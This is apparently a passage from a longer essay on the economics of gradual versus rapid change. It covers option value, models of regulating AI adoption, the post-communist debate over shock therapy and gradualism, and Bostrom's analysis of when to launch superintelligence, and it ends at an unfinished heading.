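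Waiting is worth much less if people can find out whether the change is good only by living with it. A town that waits knows no more in the second period than in the first, so the best it can do is adopt the change blindly, for an expected value of 2. It would do better to try the change on a tenth of the population, even if those people can never go back. The trial has an expected value of 0.2 in the first period. If it goes well, the town extends the change to everybody and gains 10 in the second period. If it goes badly, a tenth of the town is stuck with the change, and the town loses 3. The total expected value is 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 = 7.6.

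| Policy | If the truth becomes known with time | If only experience reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody adopts now, irreversibly | 4 | 4 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 8 | 2 |
| Everybody adopts now, reversibly | 10 | 10 |
| Irreversible trial on a tenth, extended if it goes well | 7.6 | 7.6 |

Staging a change is therefore a different policy from merely delaying it. Delay is slightly better than the trial if people would learn the truth anyway, and far worse if they wouldn't. New York's one-year pause on AI in its lower grades is a delay, so its option value depends on what people learn during the year, whether from research or from schools elsewhere that keep using chatbots.

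*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains how much a council loses by ignoring the chance to learn. In the example, such a council compares 4 for adopting now with 2 for waiting, and adopts. The prospect of news raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8. Economists call this difference of 6 quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea about insurance against risk. A council that subtracted 6 from the value of irreversible adoption would make the right choice. If the change were worth more than 6 in the first period alone, the town should adopt it at once, even though it is irreversible.

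The value of 10 for reversible adoption also depends on the change staying reversible. If it might become too entrenched for the town to undo, the value falls to 10 − 6 × (the chance of that happening). Waiting for the study is better once that chance exceeds one third.

Holding a vote before each stage does not guarantee that the town has an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, counts a sequence of decisions as an option only if there is a credible right to choose later, a limit on the losses and a real decision still to make. A council that has already signed a contract to automate every office has no option left, even if it schedules more votes. In the model, a company can watch the technology improve while it waits, but it has to run a pilot to learn how the technology works in its own organisation.

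### A technology that might bring disaster

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". Every sector using it then suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

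When the possible damage exceeds the new technology's output, a sector should adopt the technology if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the qualities of the new and old technologies and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss, where μ is the current belief that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up what a trapped sector loses, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage (δ) in excess of what the new technology produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate *g* converts a growing yearly amount into a present value.

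Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, a one in two chance that a sector gets stuck, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. The estimated chance of disaster falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 percent after 40. In this example, adoption should start slowly and speed up later, reaching every sector in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

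A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a yearly loss that starts at $1 and grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about $71. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, its present value is $500, so getting stuck with it is about seven times as bad. The benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie mostly in the distant future, so a few years' delay loses only a small share of them.

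With the same numbers, the adoption condition implies that the safest sectors, which adopt first, should switch to the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. They can switch sooner because the gain in output builds up more quickly. The riskiest sectors then have to wait much longer.

This result is fragile. The $500 figure is so high because 3.8 percent is very close to the discount rate of 4 percent. The published paper also limits the claim to large damages. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption. Since nobody knows how large the damage from AI would be, the model does not settle whether rapid progress is a reason to slow down, though it gives good reason to think that rapid progress alone is not a reason to hurry.

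In this model, companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A single tax on every sector slows adoption without changing the order. A government can change the order by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely while high-risk sectors wait until a set date.

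### How large a trial has to be

In that model, society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The justification is that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is widespread. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only through use. In Gans's model, if a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

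This matters a great deal for the town's trial, which was worth 7.6 because a tenth of the population was enough to reveal the truth. On Gans's assumption, a trial on a tenth has only a 10 percent chance of exposing a bad change. If *x* is the share of people in the trial, the first period is worth 2*x*. In the second, a good change adds 8, an undetected bad change costs 6(1 − *x*), and a detected one costs 6*x*² because the people in the trial are stuck with it. The total is

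2 + 8*x* − 6*x*²

A trial on a tenth of the town is now worth only 2.74. The best irreversible trial covers two thirds and is worth about 4.67, not much more than the 4 from adopting everywhere at once.

Gans finds that if adoption is reversible, the chance to learn is always a reason to adopt more. In the example, the whole town should try a reversible change as long as the probability that it is bad is below 40 percent, even though the change loses money on average once that probability is above 25 percent. If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn makes an optimist more cautious and can make a pessimist bolder. At a 26 percent probability of a bad change, the town expects a small loss and would refuse the change if it could learn nothing. Because it can learn, it should put about 47 percent of residents through the trial. The published version of the paper (2025) keeps the general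 conclusion that learning by use favours faster adoption.

A council should hesitate before following this advice. Doing so would put nearly half the town through an irreversible change that the council expects to do more harm than good. The calculation counts the information as a benefit to the town but doesn't account for whether the people who supply it agreed to take part.

Gans's newspaper column *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. That is sensible if small experiments reveal a lot, but in his own model they reveal very little.

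How much a small trial reveals depends on the kind of harm. Fisher and Hanemann contrast drilling for oil, where a few exploratory wells settle whether the oil is there, with clearing a forest, where biologists can study the medicinal plants without felling any trees. They thought separate research was often the better model for environmental decisions. For a gradualist, an AI system's effects on the town's budget are like the medicinal plants, because the council can study them in other towns. The experience of living under the system is more like the oil, because people learn about it mainly by trying the system themselves.

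Some effects appear only when nearly everybody has adopted a change. Gans mentions a social media algorithm that seems harmless in testing but alters people's behaviour once it is in general use. If a tenth of residents get their permits from a machine, the rest still go to meetings, so the council learns little from the trial about a town where nobody goes to them. The council can learn about such effects only from a large stage, which is the hardest kind to reverse.

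### A limit that moves with the evidence

People learn both from time and from use, and Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two in *Technology Speed Limits*. They point out that a side effect may become visible only after a technology has been used on a large scale for a long time. Neither a large one-month trial nor a tiny ten-year trial would reveal it.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides how far to scale up an irreversible technology. It may know more than the regulator, and it may gain more than society does if things go well or lose less if they go badly. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company can scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes. If it holds back, it has seen a reason for caution,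 and society does at least as well as it would have at the cap. The regulator also has no reason to abandon this policy halfway, though it would with the alternatives that offer the same guarantee.

The town could use a version of this by limiting how many offices the AI system may take over each year and revising the limit after each review. But to set the right limit, the council must work out how quickly it would expand the system if the choice were its own, which requires an estimate of the risks and a settled view of what counts as harm. The limit protects the town from a company with poor incentives, but not from the council's own mistakes about the risks or about what counts as harm.

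Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose something like stepwise approval. The regulator first decides whether to release an AI system immediately or test it in a restricted setting. If it is tested, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. They argue that taxes alone are not enough, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators cannot observe what developers really expect.

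### Giving workers time to move

In Lehr and Restrepo's *Optimal Gradualism* (2024), people already know that the change will eventually make everyone better off. The reason to go slowly is that workers whose jobs disappear need time to find other work. Polanyi made the same argument about enclosure, but with poorer data.

Lehr and Restrepo ask how much a government should tax a new technology, or competing imports, while displaced workers adjust. The best tax is higher when the technology lowers those workers' wages more, when an extra dollar is worth more to them than to other people, and when more of them are still in the disrupted jobs. The tax falls to zero as they leave those jobs.

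American workers leave disrupted jobs slowly. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that 2.7 percent a year moved out of routine jobs hit by automation, and 1.8 percent a year moved out of jobs hit by Chinese imports. At those rates, it would take about 26 and 38 years for half the workers to leave. The times are shorter once older workers retire and young people start their careers elsewhere. The model adds 2 percent a year for this turnover, which brings the times down to about 15 and 18 years.

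These estimates justify taxing automation from the mid-1980s and Chinese imports from the early 1990s at roughly 5 to 10 percent, then phasing the taxes out. Automation leaves displaced workers 1 to 3 percent worse off over their lifetimes without a tax, but slightly better off with one. The tax reduces other workers' gain of about 8 percent by one or two percentage points. If workers can save, the best policy holds the new technology back almost entirely for four or five years, which has the same effect as announcing the change in advance so that people can prepare.

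The model also suggests that Colombia opened its economy to imports too fast. Its average tariff on manufactured imports fell from 40 percent before 1990 to close to 13 percent by 1992. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that about 3 percent of affected workers could move to other industries each year, but cuts as fast as Colombia's would make sense only if 20 percent could. Their preferred policy still starts with a large immediate cut, but it keeps about a quarter of the extra protection until 2000. The Colombian government had planned to go slowly, but it sped up because it feared that companies would not believe in a gradual reform and that opponents might stop it halfway. The model does not include either danger.

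Slowing invention itself lowered welfare in Lehr and Restrepo's model. Halving the speed of technological progress reduced welfare by 0.42 percent in the automation case and 0.05 percent in the Chinese import case, even with no taxes to protect workers. A small tax on using a technology costs the economy little at first and raises money that the government can share out. Slower progress protects the same workers, but it makes production more expensive for everyone and raises no money. In principle, slower progress could still raise welfare if displaced workers suffered enough.

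This is good evidence against slowing AI research merely to protect jobs, as long as AI resembles those earlier shocks. Chinese competition disrupted the jobs of only 1.6 percent of American workers, and automation about 28 percent, so most jobs remained open to people who had to switch. If AI disrupted most occupations at once, people would have far fewer jobs to switch to. Lehr and Restrepo also leave out crowding in retraining, which they consider another important reason to go gradually.

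### Learning facts and revising values

All of these models assume that people's values stay fixed. The town in the example does not know whether the change is worth +10 or −30, but the way it judges that worth never changes. The workers in Lehr and Restrepo's model lose their jobs, but they still want the same things from life. The models therefore estimate only the value of learning facts, which is just part of the purpose of gradual transformation.

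Changing values can make a trial worth much less than it seems. If people in the trial on a tenth of the town come to approve of whatever they live with, they will approve of the change even if it is bad by the values they started with, so the council will always extend it. By those starting values, the trial is worth 0.2 + 8 − 6 = 2.2 instead of 7.6, which is barely better than waiting a period and then adopting the change blindly. If people come to approve in only half of the bad cases, the trial is worth 4.9.

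The result is very different when judged by the values people end up with. If everyone comes to like the bad change as much as a good one, the second period is worth 10 whatever happens, and the trial is worth 10.2. The council can't learn by waiting whether 2.2 or 10.2 is the right figure, because that depends on whose values count, not on what will happen. Carroll and colleagues considered eight answers to the question of whose values count and found a fault in each.

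A model of gradual transformation would have to include an answer anyway. It would also need to describe how each stage changes people's values and how long this takes. In the German survey, some views were still changing after a decade, so each period might have to last that long, in which case the benefits lost by waiting would be much larger. The model would also have to distinguish learning from mere adjustment, or it would count successful manipulation as a benefit.

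Waiting could be worth more in such a model than in the standard ones. People can change their minds by arguing about a question even without new facts, as Christiano hopes they will. This takes time but doesn't require trying anything out. People do have to try a new way of life to find out what it is like, and they may need to argue about the experience afterwards before they know what to make of it.

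*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) addresses one part of the problem by calculating the value of conserving something when nobody knows what people will want in future. This uncertainty can be a strong reason to conserve, and under some conditions it has the same effect as giving future benefits more weight. A town could use the same reasoning to keep its road committee in case residents want it again. But if automation itself makes residents lose interest in meetings, a council that consults only their new values will stop paying for the committee.

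## Gradual reform and shock therapy after communism

Between 1989 and 1991, communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union broke up. Almost thirty countries began to replace central planning with markets, some within months and others over decades, and economists still argue about which approach worked better. These transitions are the largest modern test of fast against slow change. Slow reform also carried the risk that opponents would stop it halfway, which Colombia's government feared when it sped up its tariff cuts.

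### What had to change

Under central planning, officials decided what factories made, who received it and what it cost. They kept many prices so low that shops ran out of goods. The state owned nearly all industry and rationed foreign currency. In Poland, state and cooperative enterprises produced 88 percent of measured industrial output, and the average state enterprise had 1,132 employees.

Moving to a market economy mainly required governments to let prices move, open the country to trade, stop covering factories' losses with new money, and find private owners for state firms. The American economists Lipton and Sachs (1989) proposed making most of these changes at once in Poland. Their *Summary of the Proposed Economic Program of Solidarity* called for "a sudden and comprehensive jump to a market economy". Poland's first non-communist government began a programme of this kind on 1 January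 1990. Supporters called the approach a big bang, but it became better known as shock therapy. Gradualists wanted to free some prices before others, keep state firms going while private ones grew, and establish courts and regulators before relying on markets.

Advocates of shock therapy and gradual reform agreed more than these labels suggest. Lipton and Sachs expected privatization to take many years. The Hungarian economist János Kornai wanted to stop inflation quickly but let private ownership grow slowly, mostly through new firms. Joseph Stiglitz, the best-known critic of shock therapy, accepted that countries had to stop inflation early. A country could therefore reform quickly in one respect and slowly in another, which later caused much confusion.

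### The case for speed

Lipton and Sachs (1990), in *Creating a Market Economy in Eastern Europe*, described the transition as "a seamless web". A government cannot tell which factories should close until prices reflect what things cost. If it frees prices while still printing money to cover losses, it causes inflation. If it stops covering losses without letting private firms grow, people who lose their jobs cannot find new ones. On this view, a country that tries one reform alone learns little about how the full set would work, because that reform fails without the others.

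Advocates of rapid reform also doubted that anyone could manage a slow transition. The officials who would have to run each stage had spent their careers in central planning and had close ties to the managers of state firms. A new government would be most popular in its first months, and if it spread the pain over years, workers, managers and bureaucrats in declining industries would have time to organise against it.

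Lipton and Sachs warned that official statistics would make the jump look worse than it was. In their model of a shortage, people queue until the time they waste uses up the benefit of the low price. Suppose a country has 100 units of goods at an official price of 1, and people have 125 to spend. Queuing then wastes as much value as a fifth of the goods, leaving people as well off as they would be with 80 units and no queues. If the government frees the price, the price rises to 1.25 and the queues disappear. Measured real income falls by a fifth, from 125 to 100, but people's real position improves from 80 to 100. In early 1990, a Polish editor described crying when he paid for petrol but feeling euphoric that he could fill up without hunting for fuel.

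The model holds output fixed, but Poland's output fell sharply. It also treats everyone alike, though a pensioner with plenty of time and little money may have preferred queuing to paying higher prices.

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Transition to a Market Economy*, explained how a partial reform can be worse than none. Suppose a sawmill must charge state factories 10 for a load of timber but can sell to private builders at any price. The load is worth 20 to a state factory that makes railway wagons and 12 to a builder. The builder offers 12, the sawmill accepts, and the country loses 8 in value. Under full planning, officials would have sent the timber to the factory, and in a free market the factory would have outbid the builder. Murphy and colleagues had in mind the Soviet reforms that began in 1988.

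### Winners who block the next stage

Most political scientists expected the people hurt by reform to be its main opponents. They thought conditions would get worse before they got better, and that voters would throw out the reformers when conditions were at their worst. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that voters often did throw them out, but the reforms survived. Six countries removed reform governments, among them Poland, Hungary and Estonia. Yet on a World Bank index of how far each country had freed its economy, only two scores in the whole region fell between 1989 and 1994, both slightly.

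The more serious opposition came from people who had gained from the first stage of reform. When a government opened foreign trade but kept domestic oil cheap, managers of state firms could buy oil at the low price and sell it abroad at the world price. They did not want to return to communism, but they also did not want the government to free the price of oil. Bankers, new owners who were stripping their firms of assets, and officials who protected local monopolies had similar reasons to want reform to stop halfway.

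Hellman divided the countries that had escaped war into four groups by how far they had reformed.

| Extent of reform | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in income inequality, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The countries in the middle did worst on both measures. In Russia, the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points. Hellman cautions that such figures cannot establish cause, and 1994 was early to judge, since some slow reformers had barely begun. But the pattern fits his explanation better than it fits the idea that bolder reform brings deeper losses.

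He proposed giving the losers more power. Countries with stronger political rights had reformed further, with a correlation of 0.78, and he argued that elections kept the early winners from stopping reform partway. This finding challenges reformers who wanted to protect governments from voters. It also gives planners a reason to ask, before each stage, who would profit if the process stopped there.

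### The case for gradual reform

Nobody knew whether the reforms would work. In *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1995) showed that under such uncertainty, people may accept a first step when they would refuse the whole package, because they can learn from the step and reverse it more easily than the whole package.

Here is an invented example of this logic. Suppose a country is considering two reforms that work only together and have an even chance of success. Success is worth 100. If the reforms fail, the country's best option is to undo both, for a total loss of 120. Trying both at once has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −10, so voters refuse. Now suppose the government tries one reform first, and this reveals whether the pair will succeed. The country loses 10 by living with only one reform, and another 30 if it undoes that reform.

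| Policy | If the reforms would succeed | If they would fail | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at once | +100 | −120 | −10 |
| One first, then decide | +90 | −40 | +25 |

Voters should accept the gradual version, but this result depends on how much harm a half-finished reform does. If the harm is 35 instead of 10, the gradual version is worth nothing on average, and if it is greater than 35, voters should refuse that version too. Lipton and Sachs, and Murphy and colleagues, were in effect arguing that this harm was very large.

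The result also requires the first reform to be informative. If it reveals nothing, continuing after the first reform is worth −10 on average and going back is worth −30, so voters continue and end up with two reforms they would have refused as a package at the start. Voters who foresaw this would refuse the first reform too, unless the government made it attractive in itself.

Dewatripont and Roland wanted governments to order reforms so that each one created support for the next. For instance, a government might let farmers sell their crops freely, then rely on them to support competition among the firms that sell them fertiliser. Hellman's oil exporters are the opposite case, because their profits depended on the second reform never happening. The disagreement between Hellman and Dewatripont and Roland is partly about facts, since a planner can often work out whether the winners of one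 stage would gain or lose from the next. Choosing the order is also a form of agenda control. In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition*, Dewatripont and Roland (1991) showed that a government with such control can win majorities for plans that hurt most people over time.

Another argument for gradual reform concerns unemployment. A government can close an old factory in a day, but entrepreneurs need years to build new firms. Gavin (1993), in *Unemployment and the Economics of Gradualist Policy Reform*, modelled a labour market in which job seekers reduce one another's chances of finding work. On an American estimate he cites, doubling the number of job seekers would cut each one's chance by about a fifth. Workers who leave a declining industry don't consider the delay they cause others, so too many leave at once, and the government does better to withdraw subsidies gradually.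 Gavin's model includes this crowding, which Lehr and Restrepo left out, but it assumes that everyone agrees the subsidy must eventually end and that no one tries to keep it.

### Poland, Russia, China and two slow reformers

The following figures are rounded from official statistics.

| Country | What it did | Lowest output after 1989 (1989 = 100) | Output in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Freed most prices in January 1990 and privatized large firms slowly | 82 in 1991 | 122 |
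| Russia | Freed most prices in January 1992, privatized fast, and failed to control inflation for years | 55 in 1998 | 57 |
| Belarus | Began modest reforms and reversed many of them after 1994 | 63 in 1995 | 80 |
| Uzbekistan | Kept most state controls | 83 in 1995 | 95 |
| China | Reformed in stages from 1978 | No fall | 260 |

Poland's economic output passed its 1989 level in 1996, while Russia's did so only in about 2007. A reader who compares just these two countries will probably favour the Polish approach, though both began with rapid reform, and one who compares Russia with China will probably favour gradual reform. Uzbekistan, which reformed very little, had a much smaller fall in output in the 1990s than Russia.

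Output before 1989 is a poor baseline for comparing fast and slow reformers. Lipton and Sachs quote a Polish journalist on how the planned economy used coal to make electricity, electricity to make steel, and steel to mine more coal. All of this counted as output, although little of it reached shops. Closing such plants lowered a country's recorded output, which makes slow reformers that kept them running look better by comparison. But people who lost a job or a pension suffered a real loss, whatever the old factory had been worth.

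Uzbekistan and Belarus also had particular advantages. The economist Jeromin Zettelmeyer attributed Uzbekistan's mild recession largely to its small industrial sector, its exportable cotton and its self-sufficiency in energy. Belarus received Russian subsidies worth between 10 and 20 percent of its output, according to *25 Years of Reforms in Ex-Communist Countries* (2016), a study by Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They favour rapid reform but concede that even these subsidies don't fully explain how well Belarus did.

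### China's two prices

China's success is the best evidence that a country can move from planning to markets in stages. In *How China Escaped Shock Therapy* (2021), the economist Isabella Weber describes how Chinese reformers debated through the 1980s whether to free all prices at once, and how those who preferred to start at the edges of the planned economy mostly won.

Their main tool was the dual-track price. Suppose a steel mill has to deliver 100 tons a year to the state's customers at 50 a ton, and the government lets it sell anything extra at the market price of 80. The state's customers lose nothing, because they still get their steel at 50. The mill now profits from each extra ton it can make for less than 80. Its managers also learn how to find buyers while most of its sales are still guaranteed. If the quota stays at 100 tons and output grows by 10 percent a year, the quota falls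 from all of the mill's output to 39 percent of it after ten years. Abolishing it is then a much smaller step than it would have been at the beginning.

Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland called this "reform without losers" in a 2000 article. Unlike in the sawmill example, the mill has to meet its quota before it can sell to anyone else. The Chinese state could enforce that rule, but by the late 1980s the Soviet state often could not.

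The two prices made profiteering easy. An official who could get steel at 50 and resell it at 80 made 30 a ton for doing nothing, and public anger at this contributed to the protests of 1989. These officials had the same motive to stop reform halfway as Hellman's oil exporters, but China still freed most industrial prices in the early 1990s. Two likely reasons are that the profits shrank along with the planned share and that the Communist Party was strong enough to overrule the people making them.

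In 1988 China's leaders announced that they would free most of the remaining prices quickly. People rushed to withdraw their savings and buy whatever was in the shops, and within months the government retreated. Weber sees the panic as a sign of what shock therapy might have done to China. Economists who favour faster reform reply that loose credit was already driving inflation, and that having two prices for one good made people distrust both. Either way, the government could retreat because the old controls still existed.

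Sachs and Wing Thye Woo objected in 1994 that China grew because of its starting conditions, not because it reformed slowly. About 70 percent of its workers were farmers when reform began, and they could move into new workshops and factories without state firms having to close. Only about one in seven Soviet workers farmed, and most of the rest already had jobs in state industry, so new firms could expand only by taking workers and materials from old ones. This is a strong reason to doubt that Russia could have copied China. But it doesn't explain why China's particular reforms worked, and a country with few people in state industry could still have ruined itself by freeing every price during a panic.

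### Why the cross-country studies disagree

Nearly thirty countries went through the transition, so researchers can look for patterns that do not depend on any one country. Havrylyshyn and colleagues used a European Bank for Reconstruction and Development index that scores progress towards a market economy from 1 to 4.3. They generally counted a country as a rapid reformer if its score rose by at least one point in the first three or four years. By 2013 the rapid reformers had higher incomes, less poverty and better scores on a United Nations index that includes health and education. In the slower ex-Soviet countries, the share of people living on less than $2 a day rose above 40 percent before falling, while it stayed very low in Central Europe and the Baltic states.

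Godoy and Stiglitz (2006), in *Growth, Initial Conditions, Law and Speed of Privatization in Transition Countries*, appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found that countries that privatized faster grew more slowly, and that good legal institutions mattered a great deal. They criticized earlier studies for confusing the speed of privatization with its extent, and for neglecting the possibility that countries with better prospects found it easier to reform.

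These findings can both be true, because they concern different kinds of speed. Poland freed its prices and trade almost overnight but took years to sell its large firms. Russia distributed its firms quickly while other reforms stalled. The evidence is mixed even on privatization alone. *Methods of Privatization and Economic Growth in Transition Economies* (2005) found that in 23 countries, mass privatization, in which governments transferred many firms to the public at once, raised growth, while other methods had no clear effect.

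How researchers label countries matters as much as the statistics. Havrylyshyn and colleagues class Russia as an "aborted big-bang" because Yegor Gaidar, who designed its reforms, soon lost office and his successors undid part of his work. That description is fair, but if researchers move every failed attempt at rapid reform into a separate category, the remaining attempts will look safer than they were. A government considering rapid reform cannot know whether its attempt will later be classed as aborted. Conversely, Havrylyshyn and colleagues put Hungary among the rapid reformers because its score rose early, yet Hellman describes its first elected government as explicitly gradualist and able to build on reforms from the communist period.

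The slow group is just as mixed. Few of its governments introduced one stage, examined the results and then asked people about the next. In Ukraine, the old elite delayed reform for years and grew rich in the meantime. Comparing Poland with Ukraine therefore provides much more evidence about stalling than about careful staging. No post-communist country in the sample built good institutions before freeing its markets, so that version of gradualism remains untested.

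Starting conditions make all these comparisons harder, because the countries that moved fastest also tended to be closer to Western Europe and to have spent less time under central planning. *Recovery and Growth in Transition* (Havrylyshyn, 2001) reviewed a decade of studies and found that both policy and starting conditions mattered, but that researchers disagreed about the importance of particular reforms. *Decline and Growth in Transition Economies* (Iwasaki and Kumo, 2016) pooled the results of more than a hundred studies and found that reform policies had a small positive effect on output, while inflation and regional wars had large negative ones. This evidence suggests that avoiding runaway inflation mattered more than choosing the right speed for everything else. It supports stabilizing prices quickly, but does not settle how fast to privatize factories.

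### The dispute over deaths

Russian men's life expectancy at birth fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee argued in *The Lancet* that rapid privatization was partly responsible. They found that, across the post-communist countries, mass privatization was associated with a rise of about 13 percent in deaths among working-age men. They thought men died because they lost their jobs, along with the clinics and other services that Soviet firms had provided. The link was weaker where more people belonged to clubs, churches or unions.

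John Earle and Scott Gehlbach soon reanalysed the data and found that the link did not hold up when they recalculated the measure of privatization, allowed a short delay before it could affect deaths, or took account of each country's existing trend. They also found no sign that Russian regions that privatized more had more deaths in the early 1990s. Christopher Gerry, Tomasz Mickiewicz and Zlatko Nikoloski also disputed the result. Alcohol is a strong alternative explanation. Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against drinking had saved many lives in the late 1980s, and some of the men it saved may have died once vodka became cheap again.

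In 2017, Aytalina Azarova and colleagues, including King, compared Russian towns that each depended on a single industry, asking residents when their relatives had died. Working-age men in towns that privatized fast were 13 percent more likely to die than those in towns that privatized slowly, with a margin of error from 1 to 26 percent. This is better evidence than the comparison between countries, because all the towns had the same national government and much the same access to vodka. But the pace of privatization was not random, so the fast towns may have differed in other ways. The lower end of the range is also close to no effect. The estimated increase is far smaller than the total rise in deaths, so fast privatization could explain only part of it.

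If the estimate is right, going more slowly would have saved many lives. A promise to reverse bad stages would not have protected these men, because taking back a factory would not have undone their deaths. It is less clear that a pause would have revealed the danger in time, since researchers were still arguing about the effect more than twenty years later, with far better data than any Russian official had in 1993.

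### Judgment, capture and values

In 1990, Poles could tell whether life was better than the year before, but not which reform was responsible, because prices, trade and money had all changed together. China's reforms came more gradually, so farmers and factory managers had a better chance to judge each change separately. But they had far less say over what came next, and the government crushed protests by people who demanded a greater say. In 1993, Poles were able to vote out the parties most closely associated with their country's reforms.

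The reforms continued anyway. Polish voters may have accepted the change but wanted it managed more gently, or they may have had no practical way to reverse it. According to Roland's *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies*, both camps of reformers wanted to make reform irreversible. Supporters of the big bang hoped that speed would keep the next government from undoing the reforms, while gradualists wanted each stage to give more people a reason to continue. Neither plan is much like gradual transformation, in which residents keep the power to go back.

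Gradual reform gave some governments time to correct mistakes, as China did in 1988, but elsewhere it gave insiders time to take control. Fast reform did not reliably prevent capture either. In *After the Big Bang*, Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) modelled a country that privatizes before it has working courts. An owner who strips a factory's assets instead of investing in it then has a reason to oppose the rule of law, because honest courts would threaten what he has taken. Under both approaches, much depended on whether anyone other than the early winners could force the next decision. In the imagined town, the company that runs the AI system would be one of those winners.

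The comparison is weakest where people had to decide what to value. Lipton and Sachs wrote that the leaders of Eastern Europe's revolutions wanted a "return to Europe", and that hardly anyone in power still argued for a third way between socialism and capitalism. Poles could visit West Germany and see roughly where they were going. They disagreed about how to get there and who should pay for it, and economists could judge the results by incomes, jobs and deaths. Joan's town has no such example to visit, and its residents may come to disagree about what counts as a good result. East Germans went through the fastest transition, and more than 25 years later their views on how much the state owes people who are ill still differed from those of West Germans.

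## What slowing down costs

If fast privatization killed some Russian men, reformers should have gone more slowly. But waiting can also kill people whom the change would have saved. About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, a society that lived with one stage for ten years before deciding on the next would let up to 620 million people die in the meantime, and Christiano had in mind a longer wait, of generations. Those who die gain nothing from what the survivors learn and can't vote on whether the wait was worth it, so stepwise approval counts only the people who survive the delay.

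### The case for people alive now

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) quantifies this objection. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation may kill her, but she will certainly die without it. Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist (a person-affecting perspective) and leaves future generations for later work.

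He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

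(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent.

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. His formula for the best delay amounts to a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk of killing everybody falls. If that risk falls by 10 percent a year, then under this rule people should launch when it reaches about 19 percent. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

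Faster safety research can either lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, because waiting gains them little. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent a year, but only 1.7 years if it falls by 90 percent, because the work is soon done.

Discounting the future usually lengthens the best delay, because it gives much less weight to centuries of extra life but only slightly less to dying next year. Risk aversion lengthens the delay too, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, people have a reason to hurry. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, for a risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

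| Starting risk | Years of life only | With a 3% yearly discount | Life also twice as good afterwards | Risk aversion added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months and 25 percent for the next year, then much more slowly. He therefore favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause at that point makes sense for safety,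 but it does much less to help values keep pace, because the public has not yet lived with the system.

### Why the old and the young should disagree

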